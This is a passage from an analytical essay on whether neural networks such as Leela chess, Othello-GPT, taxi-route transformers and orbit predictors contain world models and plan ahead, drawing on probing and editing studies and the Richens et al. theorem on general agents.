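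The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the one that had been changed and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to take 50% to about 37%.

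They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They blocked this connection by setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds by more than 1.5, where a drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. A probe based on the same connection identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same sort of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

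These results show that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. Chess players also need to know what the later move would achieve, and another of Jenner's experiments tests more directly whether Leela has this information. Some of Leela's attention heads link each square to the squares that a particular piece, such as a rook or a knight, could reach from it. If the third move puts a rook on a square, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from there.

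The researchers blocked the information these heads carried away from the third move's square, but left the link that represents the move itself. They tested this on puzzles that continued beyond the third move, and in 60% of them the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. This is good evidence that Leela uses some of the consequences of a future move, but it doesn't show that Leela represents the whole future board.

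Jenner and colleagues state several limits. They don't know exactly how the look-ahead works. They tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they can't tell whether Leela compares different lines. They chose difficult positions, and chess may favour looking ahead more than most tasks do. The results are also weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The two squares were the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, many of which involve sacrifices, but in only 47% of the original set. Some of what they found may therefore be a mechanism for handling sacrifices.

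### Longer lines and overruled solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar effects for the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. This suggests that Leela compares alternatives, a possibility Jenner's study had left open.

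But the results varied a lot with the pattern of squares that the moves landed on. One attention head mattered more when checkmate was near and another when it wasn't. Cruz says the experiments can't show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The variation looks more like the product of several specialised methods than of one set of rules that Leela applies to every move, although a specialised method can still predict consequences. Cruz suggests testing such networks on chess with slightly different rules. A network that had learned only particular patterns would presumably play badly, but so might one that had learned the normal rules and couldn't stop applying them.

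*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports the more awkward finding that in many puzzles, Leela would have played the right move if it had stopped at an earlier layer, but its final output was wrong. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner's team, Sandmann's team collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, often within two of the player's own moves.

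The look-ahead still seemed to work. Patching and blocking connections gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, though with smaller effects, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers made Leela's play too cautious. When they adjusted a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the cautious play sometimes helps.

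These puzzles make the use condition harder to apply. In one of them, blocking the connection from the third move's square reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead affected the output, but Leela would have played a different move either way. I think that in such positions Leela has a model that influences its choice without deciding it. Carlsmith doesn't require an agent to plan in all circumstances, so Leela can still count as a planner in the positions where look-ahead determines its move. But finding a planning mechanism inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do, and someone who saw Leela miss a simple checkmate could easily conclude, wrongly, that it hadn't looked ahead.

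### Feedforward networks and time to think

If planning means using predictions about later moves to choose the next one, Leela is a counterexample to Garfinkel's doubts about feedforward networks. Fifteen layers, far fewer than he expected, are apparently enough to look a few moves ahead, though nothing in these studies suggests a search through thousands of positions. Leela's network still fails Garfinkel's own condition, because it can't improve its choice of move by spending longer on a position. So this is evidence of what Carlsmith called Joe-planning, which doesn't require that kind of improvement.

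The Sokoban network is closer to satisfying both of them. Its moves improve when the player is held still, which is almost exactly Carlsmith's repeated-input test for Ben-planning. The improvement presumably lasts only until the next puzzle, when the network starts with a blank state.

Gains from extra time have a serious weakness as evidence of planning, though, because a network that can't use extra time could still plan, and the test would miss it completely. A second network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on the same puzzles may be an example. It was a ResNet, which has no state to carry forward and so can't benefit from standing still. Yet a probe could read its future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, about as well as in the recurrent network. The routes became easier to read over the first few layers, as if the ResNet were building in successive layers what the recurrent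 network builds in successive runs. The ResNet solved fewer puzzles, and the case that it uses these routes is weaker, because the evidence they describe comes from probes rather than interventions.

Guez and colleagues had already found that adding layers to a network could partly replace running the same layers repeatedly. On medium-difficulty puzzles, a nine-layer version of their network that ran once per move eventually solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for the three-layer version that ran three times per move.

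When a network does better with extra time, the gain is still useful evidence, because it is easy to measure and, unlike probing, doesn't require researchers to know what a plan would look like inside the network. Researchers probing a Sokoban network could guess that a plan would consist of directions on squares, and those probing a chess network knew the best line before they looked for it. With a system that acts in a less orderly environment, researchers would first have to guess what its plans were about, and a failed search might mean only that they had guessed wrong.

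## Sequence models that encode a game board or a street map

The networks that play Sokoban and chess were trained to choose good moves. A sequence model is instead trained to predict the next token in a series, such as the next word in a text or the next move in a game. It isn't rewarded for winning the game or reaching a destination. If such a model turns out to contain a representation of a board or a street map, we can ask what that representation amounts to in a system that wasn't trained to plan.

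### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its input did not include the board, the colours or the rules, or indicate that the square C4 is next to B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games.

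On new games, the move that the first version rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain the first version's low error rate. Li's team trained another copy without the games that begin with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

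They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with one extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7% for the version trained on random games and 9.4% for the championship version. On an untrained network the same probes were wrong about 25% of the time, so the low error rates weren't due to the probes alone.

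To find out whether the network uses this board, the researchers edited it. They picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there, and let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited predictions against the edited board. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

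### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the first study's conclusion that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. It found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, which the earlier probes had tested for. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time, while one for black, white and empty reached only about 75%. The colour probe did worse because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a weighted sum can't make that switch.

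Editing the board became much simpler with the right encoding. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer turned one of "your" discs into one of "mine" and left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the encoded board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Late in a game, most of the empty squares may be legal moves, so the network might use a shortcut to find them. But editing the encoded board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda's team suspect that several mechanisms operate in parallel.

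Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and they found that the features were very similar across models.

Three of the original researchers have since tried to define what they had found. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, the world is in some state $w$, the network receives an observation $\alpha(w)$, and $f_1$ is the part of the network up to a chosen layer. That layer contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$ for which

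$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the world. For Othello-GPT, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves, $g$ is the linear probe and $\varphi(w)$ is the board. They call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function gets $\varphi(w)$ straight from the input. This rules out the sort of cheap representation that made a tree stump look well informed. Whether a square is empty fails the test, because the list of moves shows that directly, but the colours of the discs pass.

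This is a stricter version of the tracking reading. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explicitly don't require the network to simulate the results of actions, leaving that to future work. They judge a network by its internals rather than its accuracy. A program that looked up the right noughts-and-crosses board for every list of moves would never make a mistake, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. The program would be hard to exclude under Carlsmith's close-enough standard, because it behaves the same as a program that has a model.

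### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether all the sequences a model would accept as valid are consistent with a single world, without examining the model's activations.

They first show why counting legal predictions is a weak test. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will name a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. You may have to look many moves ahead to tell two positions apart.

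In their main example, Vafa's team used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and then a list of compass directions. The team trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. For new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the routes the models produced were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

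The new tests compare continuations. Let $L_W(q)$ be all the series of turns that a driver could really make from situation $q$, and let $L_m(s)$ be all those that the model accepts after a route $s$, meaning that it gives each turn a probability above 1%. For two situations $q_1$ and $q_2$, the boundary $B_W(q_1,q_2)$ contains the shortest series of turns that are possible from the first but not from the second. "North, north, east" might be in it if the same turns from $q_2$ would end at a wall. *Distinction recall* is the share of these that the model also accepts after a route to $q_1$ and rejects after a route to $q_2$:

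$$\frac{\big|B_W(q_1,q_2)\cap\big(L_m(s_1)\setminus L_m(s_2)\big)\big|}{\big|B_W(q_1,q_2)\big|}.$$

*Distinction precision* is the share of the model's distinctions that are real. *Compression* compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should accept exactly the same continuations after both, so a pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

The researchers also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let it continue. A valid route to the destination always remained.

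| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

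If 1% of turns are replaced at random, about two thirds of 40-turn routes have no detour. So unless the routes were much longer than that, the fall to 69% means the model trained on shortest paths rarely recovered from even one wrong turn.

The recall scores are weaker evidence against the model. A model trained only on shortest paths can be expected to give a wasteful turn a very low probability, even if it encodes the street, and the test then counts that turn as one the model rejects. Part of the low score may therefore reflect what the model learned about drivers rather than gaps in its map of the streets. The detours don't have this problem, because the researchers made the odd turn themselves and only had the model continue from it.

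Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added a made-up one only when a route left no alternative. The map from the random-walk model still had streets that passed over others and streets labelled north-west that ran east. Occasional errors in otherwise correct routes would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

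However, that strange map came from the model that coped best with detours. Even when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns at random, 74% of its routes were valid. The map is incoherent because the model often accepts different continuations after two routes to the same corner, but the incoherence did little harm on this task. A faulty map clearly mattered only for the two models trained on shortest paths.

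Othello-GPT shows the same contrast. Vafa's team applied their tests to the two original versions. The one trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and it kept playing legally after forced moves. The championship version did badly on both and failed as soon as the researchers forced a move, although the two versions had looked alike on the older tests. Expert players and drivers in a hurry cover only a small part of the possible games and routes. MuZero's model had a similar weakness.

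### Planets without forces

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what a trained model carries over to a new task. They compare Kepler with Newton. Kepler could predict a planet's position because he knew that planets move in ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force, and could then work out many other things. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that Newton's ideas "were able to generalize to new tasks".

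The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It did this almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that already works with Newton's law,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

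They gave the model 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind the model's answers. The program found a different law in each of five samples, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they instead gave a network the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

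The general version of this test, the *inductive bias probe*, can also be applied to Othello. The researchers randomly labelled each possible board 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled games, and checked its guesses on other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same guess for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different guesses for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training on Othello had not made the transformer rely more on the board, and had made it more likely to give different boards the same guess.

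The boards the model grouped together tended to have the same legal moves. In a related experiment, the researchers had another type of network reconstruct the board itself. The network often got some discs wrong, but its mistaken board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered "enough of" the board for the task it was trained on.

This result is compatible with probes that read Othello boards almost perfectly, because the two tests measure different things. A network can hold the whole board in its activations along with much else, such as the order of the moves, and further training may build on any of it. Vafa and colleagues also point out that when several descriptions of the world can be read from the same activations, a probe can't show which one the network relies on. The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT relies on its board to predict moves, but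 not whether it would use the board for anything else.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way Vafa's team had encoded position. The team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two. The trained network had only partly learned which intervals were close together ($R^2$ of about 0.86), and without reliable distances it could hardly have worked out a force that depends on distance.

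Liu's team gave their own networks plain coordinates and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they had available. With the last 100, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost exactly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the probe could read the force better than the dimensions, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. The first kind of network, a Kepler, made better long-range predictions than the second, which looks like a Newton.

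There is a reason to be careful about the Newton. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+\frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t^2.$$

A network that holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one therefore already contains the force, as a weighted sum of the three. The probe shows that the force is available, but showing that the network uses it would require something like an edit, and showing that it would carry over would require a new task. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler setting than Vafa's, with one planet and one time scale.

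### Maps, orreries and simulators

Much of this disagreement is about which questions we must be able to answer using a model. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) suggested that being a model is a matter of degree and described three grades, using the solar system as his example.

A *map* shows the sizes of the planets and their distances from the sun. You can use it to work out how many Earths would fit inside Jupiter's red spot, but not where Jupiter will be in three weeks. An *orrery* is a clockwork model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits, so it can show when they will next line up. But the orbits are built into the gears, so you would have to rebuild it to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. A *simulator* calculates the motion of every body from the forces between them, so it can also show what would happen after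 the swap. It needs far more computation, though, and the user has to specify the starting conditions in detail.

Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* summarises a blog post by Andreas and lists a look-up table, which stores answers to a fixed list of questions, as a weaker kind of model than the map. She also points out that all of these are tools, useful only to someone who can use them, and that it is unclear what the user is when the model is inside a brain or a machine.

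On this scale, the orbit network is a good orrery, though it failed a test for simulators. That failure matters to someone who wants to push an asteroid off its course and so needs the forces, but not to an astronomer who only wants the date of the next eclipse. The taxi models were supposed to have learned a map, and the best of them learned a usable one that includes some impossible streets. Othello-GPT's board is a map of the current position, but it also works as an orrery because each new move updates it according to the rules of Othello. The editing experiments show that the model can start from boards that no game could reach, but nothing suggests that it could play by different rules without retraining.

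Andreas placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries, and thought they might move up when they could reason in writing before answering. As an example of how far they were from a simulator, he noted that researchers could edit a language model to name Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple without changing what it said about who ran Google. He compared this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else.

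### Who asks the questions

All these networks have a world model on the tracking reading. Even the taxi model with the worst map usually represents its current street corner correctly.

On the action-outcome reading, the orbit network does not qualify, because nobody acts in its data. It predicts how the planets will move but has never had to represent what would happen if someone acted on them. Othello-GPT has a better claim. A move in Othello is legal only if it would flip at least one disc, so to predict legal moves from the board, the network has to compute whether each possible move would flip any. Nanda and colleagues also found that it encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this information changes its predictions.

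Under the queryable-model reading, how well a network qualifies depends on its training data. We can query Othello-GPT about a move by adding it to the list of moves and decoding the new board with a probe, and we can chain as many moves as we like. For the version trained on random games, the decoded board should be accurate even after moves no sensible player would make. We can query the taxi models in the same way, but the ones trained on shortest paths fail after a turn that a good driver wouldn't take, which is the kind of untried action this reading is meant to cover.

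In all of these experiments, though, a researcher poses the question. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out several moves and compares the resulting boards before it predicts one. So, like the GPT-3-like system that Carlsmith imagined writing a business plan, it doesn't seem to meet the use condition. Its internal board does help to select its output, as the edits show. But it assigns a move a high probability because such moves tend to come next in games like those in its training data, and the version trained on random games wasn't trained to rank winning moves above losing ones.

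Calling Othello-GPT a planner predicts nothing beyond the fact that it names legal moves, so the label is as empty as it was for the thermostat. The taxi model trained on shortest paths is harder to classify. It was never rewarded for arriving, yet treating it as a planner whose goal is to reach the destination quickly predicts nearly all its ordinary routes, including routes between places it has never connected before. But like the navigation program with its stored turns, it can fail when something forces it off the expected route, so it isn't a planner if the close-enough standard covers closed roads. The random-walk model has a much better map of the city but looks less like a planner. It would choose worse routes in normal traffic because nothing in its training favoured short ones.

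An engineer could make either the random-walk model or Othello-GPT part of a planner without changing its weights. For Othello, the planner would need a search that adds possible moves to the list, reads the resulting boards with Nanda's probe, counts the discs and picks the move that leads to the best position. The search would be the user that Mitchell asks about, much as an agent built around a language model may use the model's knowledge. The board inside the network would not change, but the combined system would choose its moves by predicting their results.

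## The theorem that a general agent's policy contains a world model

Nobody can tell Othello-GPT which board to aim for. An agent that accepts many different goals reveals more to an observer, because its choices show which outcomes it treats as more likely. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can set it goals and watch its first moves can work out how its environment behaves. They conclude that any agent trained to handle varied, long tasks must learn a world model. If so, broad competence might already guarantee part of what the APS definition lists as a separate requirement.

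### Agents, goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition model, with no rewards. Richens and colleagues write $P_{ss'}(a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They assume finitely many states, at least two actions, probabilities that never change, and an agent that sees the whole state. They also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other by some sequence of actions.

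In the simplest goals, the agent must reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations, each of which must succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

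The agent is a deterministic policy whose input includes the goal, $\psi$, as well as the history. It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of that depth or less,

$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi').$$

So $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible robot would repair the machine 40% of the time, a robot with a $\delta$ of 0.25 has to repair it at least 30% of the time.

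Theorem 1 is that the policy of any such agent, for $n>1$, fully determines an estimate of every transition probability. If $p$ is the true value of $P_{ss'}(a)$ and $\hat p$ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error scales as $\mathcal{O}(\delta/\sqrt n)+\mathcal{O}(1/n)$. For a transition with probability 0.3, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ on goals of depth 101 gives an estimate within 0.07 of the true value. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ would have to handle goals about nine times as deep for the same guarantee.

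Richens and colleagues use the term "world model" only for estimates like $\hat p$, not for a representation of the current state, such as the one Othello-GPT has of the board. Their theorem is therefore about actions and their outcomes, not just about tracking the current state.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a delivery robot gets through a stiff door on 30% of its pushes, and an outsider wants to learn that rate without testing the door. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can flash a green light and then get through at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or flash a red light and then get through more than $k$ times. It returns to the door after each push and has no time limit. The robot can't affect how many pushes succeed, so its only real decision is which light to flash.

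| $k$ | At most $k$ successes (green) | More than $k$ successes (red) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

As the outsider raises $k$, the best possible robot switches to green at 3, the median number of successes. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. The method isn't usually this exact, since a door that opened on 33% of pushes would also give 0.3.

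A worse robot may switch at a different point. If its $\delta$ is 0.5, it may choose the less likely option whenever that option is at least half as likely as the other. That condition holds when $k$ is 2 or 3, so the first green light might come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Ten pushes correspond to a goal depth of 21 (the light, plus two sub-goals for each push), for which the theorem limits the error to 0.205. With 1,000 pushes, the limit would be about 0.02.

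The outsider needs only the robot's first action for each value of $k$, so she never has to watch it push the door. She can repeat this for every other state, action and outcome. The proof relies only on the agent's competence at goals of this kind, not at every goal up to depth $n$.

The bound is less informative for rare outcomes. If a push has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the hinge, the estimate from an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.1 at depth 101 could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Richens and colleagues accept that a competent agent need not have learned about such outcomes.

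### Recovering the model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. This table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of experience.

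| Steps of experience | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 100 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much more when the agent had more experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked well on average, which suggests it doesn't need the theorem's strict assumption.

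However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience, stored them, and used them to choose its first action. The recovery method used only the agents' actions, but it recovered a model that the designers had built in. The experiment shows that the extraction works, but it doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one. The Sokoban and chess networks provide more direct evidence of that.

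### Goals that end after one step

The bound doesn't apply when $n=1$, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result about *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Even if an agent like this is optimal for every such goal, its policy doesn't constrain any individual transition probability.

Suppose a robot at a junction turns left whenever its goal is to be at the charger on the next step. This is optimal if left gets it there 90% of the time and right 10%. It is also optimal if both turns are equally likely to get it there, whether that chance is half or almost zero. The proof generalises this case. If every action has the same effects, any policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

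But if the policy is optimal, turning left must be at least as likely as turning right to lead to the charger. Suppose the robot also turns right when its goal is the stairs. Its policy then pairs outcomes with actions in much the same way as the stored list "left, charger; right, stairs", the original example of a model on the action-outcome reading. The causal relationships that Carlsmith requires need not include numerical probabilities. So a myopic agent that can pursue several goals may lack a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues but still have one on the action-outcome reading.

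### A model that the agent need not consult

Richens, Everitt and Abel first published the theorem in 2025, without Bellot as an author, under the title *General agents need world models*. "Contain" describes the result better than "need", which could suggest that the agent relies on the model when it acts. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

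An agent could satisfy the proof by using a lookup table, without consulting anything we would call a model. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With ten attempts for each, a table of about 20,000 entries could list the right first action for every test goal. Another 400 entries could list the action to take in each state to head for each of the others. An outsider could extract a good transition model from this table, but the agent would only be looking up entries. Whoever filled in the table would have needed the transition probabilities or a great deal of trial and error.

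The forum post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum from "glorified look-up tables", whose policy is fixed before deployment, to idealised agents that model their environment and adapt. Agents at either end could pass the outsider's test. But Chu and colleagues count "closed-loop use", which the theorem doesn't establish, among the capabilities that distinguish world models from mere predictors. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) is more permissive, noting that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

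An agent can also consult a model that the theorem can't be used to find. The robot with a floor plan of the wrong building always uses its plan, but it fails at most of its goals, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues have a variant for such cases. If the agent has its own model of the environment and does well by that model's standards, the same method recovers the model, including its errors. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was supposed to prove.

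The edit that showed whether the robot used its floor plan would also distinguish a planner from the lookup table. Changing one probability stored in a planner changes every choice that depends on it, but the lookup table has only thousands of separate entries and no such probability to change. Richens and colleagues argue that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly after an edit already assumes that it has a causal model, so using edits to prove that it has one risks circularity. That is a reasonable concern about showing that a model exists. But if the outsider has already extracted a model, she can use edits to answer the narrower question of whether the agent relies on it.

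So the theorem implies that a broadly competent agent almost automatically satisfies the action-outcome reading. It also provides a model that an outsider can query, though the agent itself may be unable to. Broad competence does not guarantee that the agent meets the use condition.

Advanced capability, as Carlsmith defines it, also doesn't imply the breadth that the theorem requires. A system can qualify by outperforming the best humans at hacking alone. AlphaGo Zero's network has only ever had one goal, so an outsider can't offer it choices between goals. Grimm and colleagues' results on value equivalence suggest the same, since many wrong models are good enough for a single reward. The requirement of a world model therefore still excludes some narrow systems, even on the action-outcome reading.

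### When the door changes

Under Carlsmith's close-enough standard, it may not matter whether the agent consults its model. If we can predict everything the table-driven robot does by treating it as a planner that knows the door opens 30% of the time, the robot counts as a planner. The objection that we can extract a model from the robot's policy but the robot never consults it would then be about a difference that never affects behaviour.

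This answer is better for general agents than it was for the thermostat, whose behaviour a simple rule predicts just as well. No comparable rule exists for an agent that can handle any goal. Twenty states and five actions make 100 pairs, and a goal can require the agent to reach any set of those pairs, so there are $2^{100}$ possible sets, or about $10^{30}$, too many to list in a table. Describing the agent as a planner with 2,000 transition probabilities is far shorter and predicts the same choices. I think this is a good reason to expect that a truly general agent computes its choices from something like a model, although the theorem doesn't imply it.

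For an agent that handles only the 20,000 test choices, the standard gives a clear answer only if we specify which situations the predictions must cover. Suppose someone oils the door so that it now opens on 80% of pushes. A planner that learns of this can change one number and then make good choices about every goal that involves the door. The table will keep giving the old answers until someone rewrites the entries. Richens and colleagues assume that the probabilities never change, so this difference can't arise in their setting, but a deployed system would encounter it constantly.

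Two of them, Richens and Everitt, had already shown in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Such an agent needs to know more than an agent that only handles new goals. For instance, knowing how often two things change together, but not which causes the other, can be enough to pursue any goal while the environment stays the same, but not if something interferes with one of the two.

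In that earlier work, the researchers could examine how the agent's policy varied with a known change. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that has to infer from experience which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions at the same place, and the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at that place must differ between them. The memory has to differ because the actions do, and the agent acts only through its memory, so this result comes closer to showing that the agent uses what it remembers.

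But when an agent remembers which environment it is in, that is only tracking. To recover the effects of actions, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a further set of test goals. Under that assumption, they prove that a decoder can approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from the memory.

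They illustrate both results with a corridor that leads to a fork, in a world where the controls for "up" and "down" are sometimes swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, worse than guessing, because it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory did so 75% to 88% of the time. When an agent first reached the fork, its internal state did not show whether the controls were swapped. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, a probe could detect this from its memory with at least 97% accuracy. For one of these agents, a decoder used the memory to predict the next position from the fork and was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.

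### Partial sight and uneven skill

Few real systems see the whole state of their environment, and many choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its light will satisfy our goal half the time, at least half as often as the best robot. Its $\delta$ is therefore at most 0.5, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures.

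The theorem extends to partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent, which may never know where it is or whether it has achieved its goal. There is no time limit, so after its first action the agent can wander at random and will eventually push the door often enough. Cifuentes points out that the only "reasoning" comes at the first step, when the agent decides which result is more likely. A penalty for slowness might make the result false. The result does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state, because a completely blind agent could then be optimal without knowing anything about its environment.

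I think this is further evidence that the theorem isn't really about planning. An agent can pass the outsider's test by comparing two probabilities and then moving at random, which is very different from how Carlsmith's traveller chooses between a flight and a drive.

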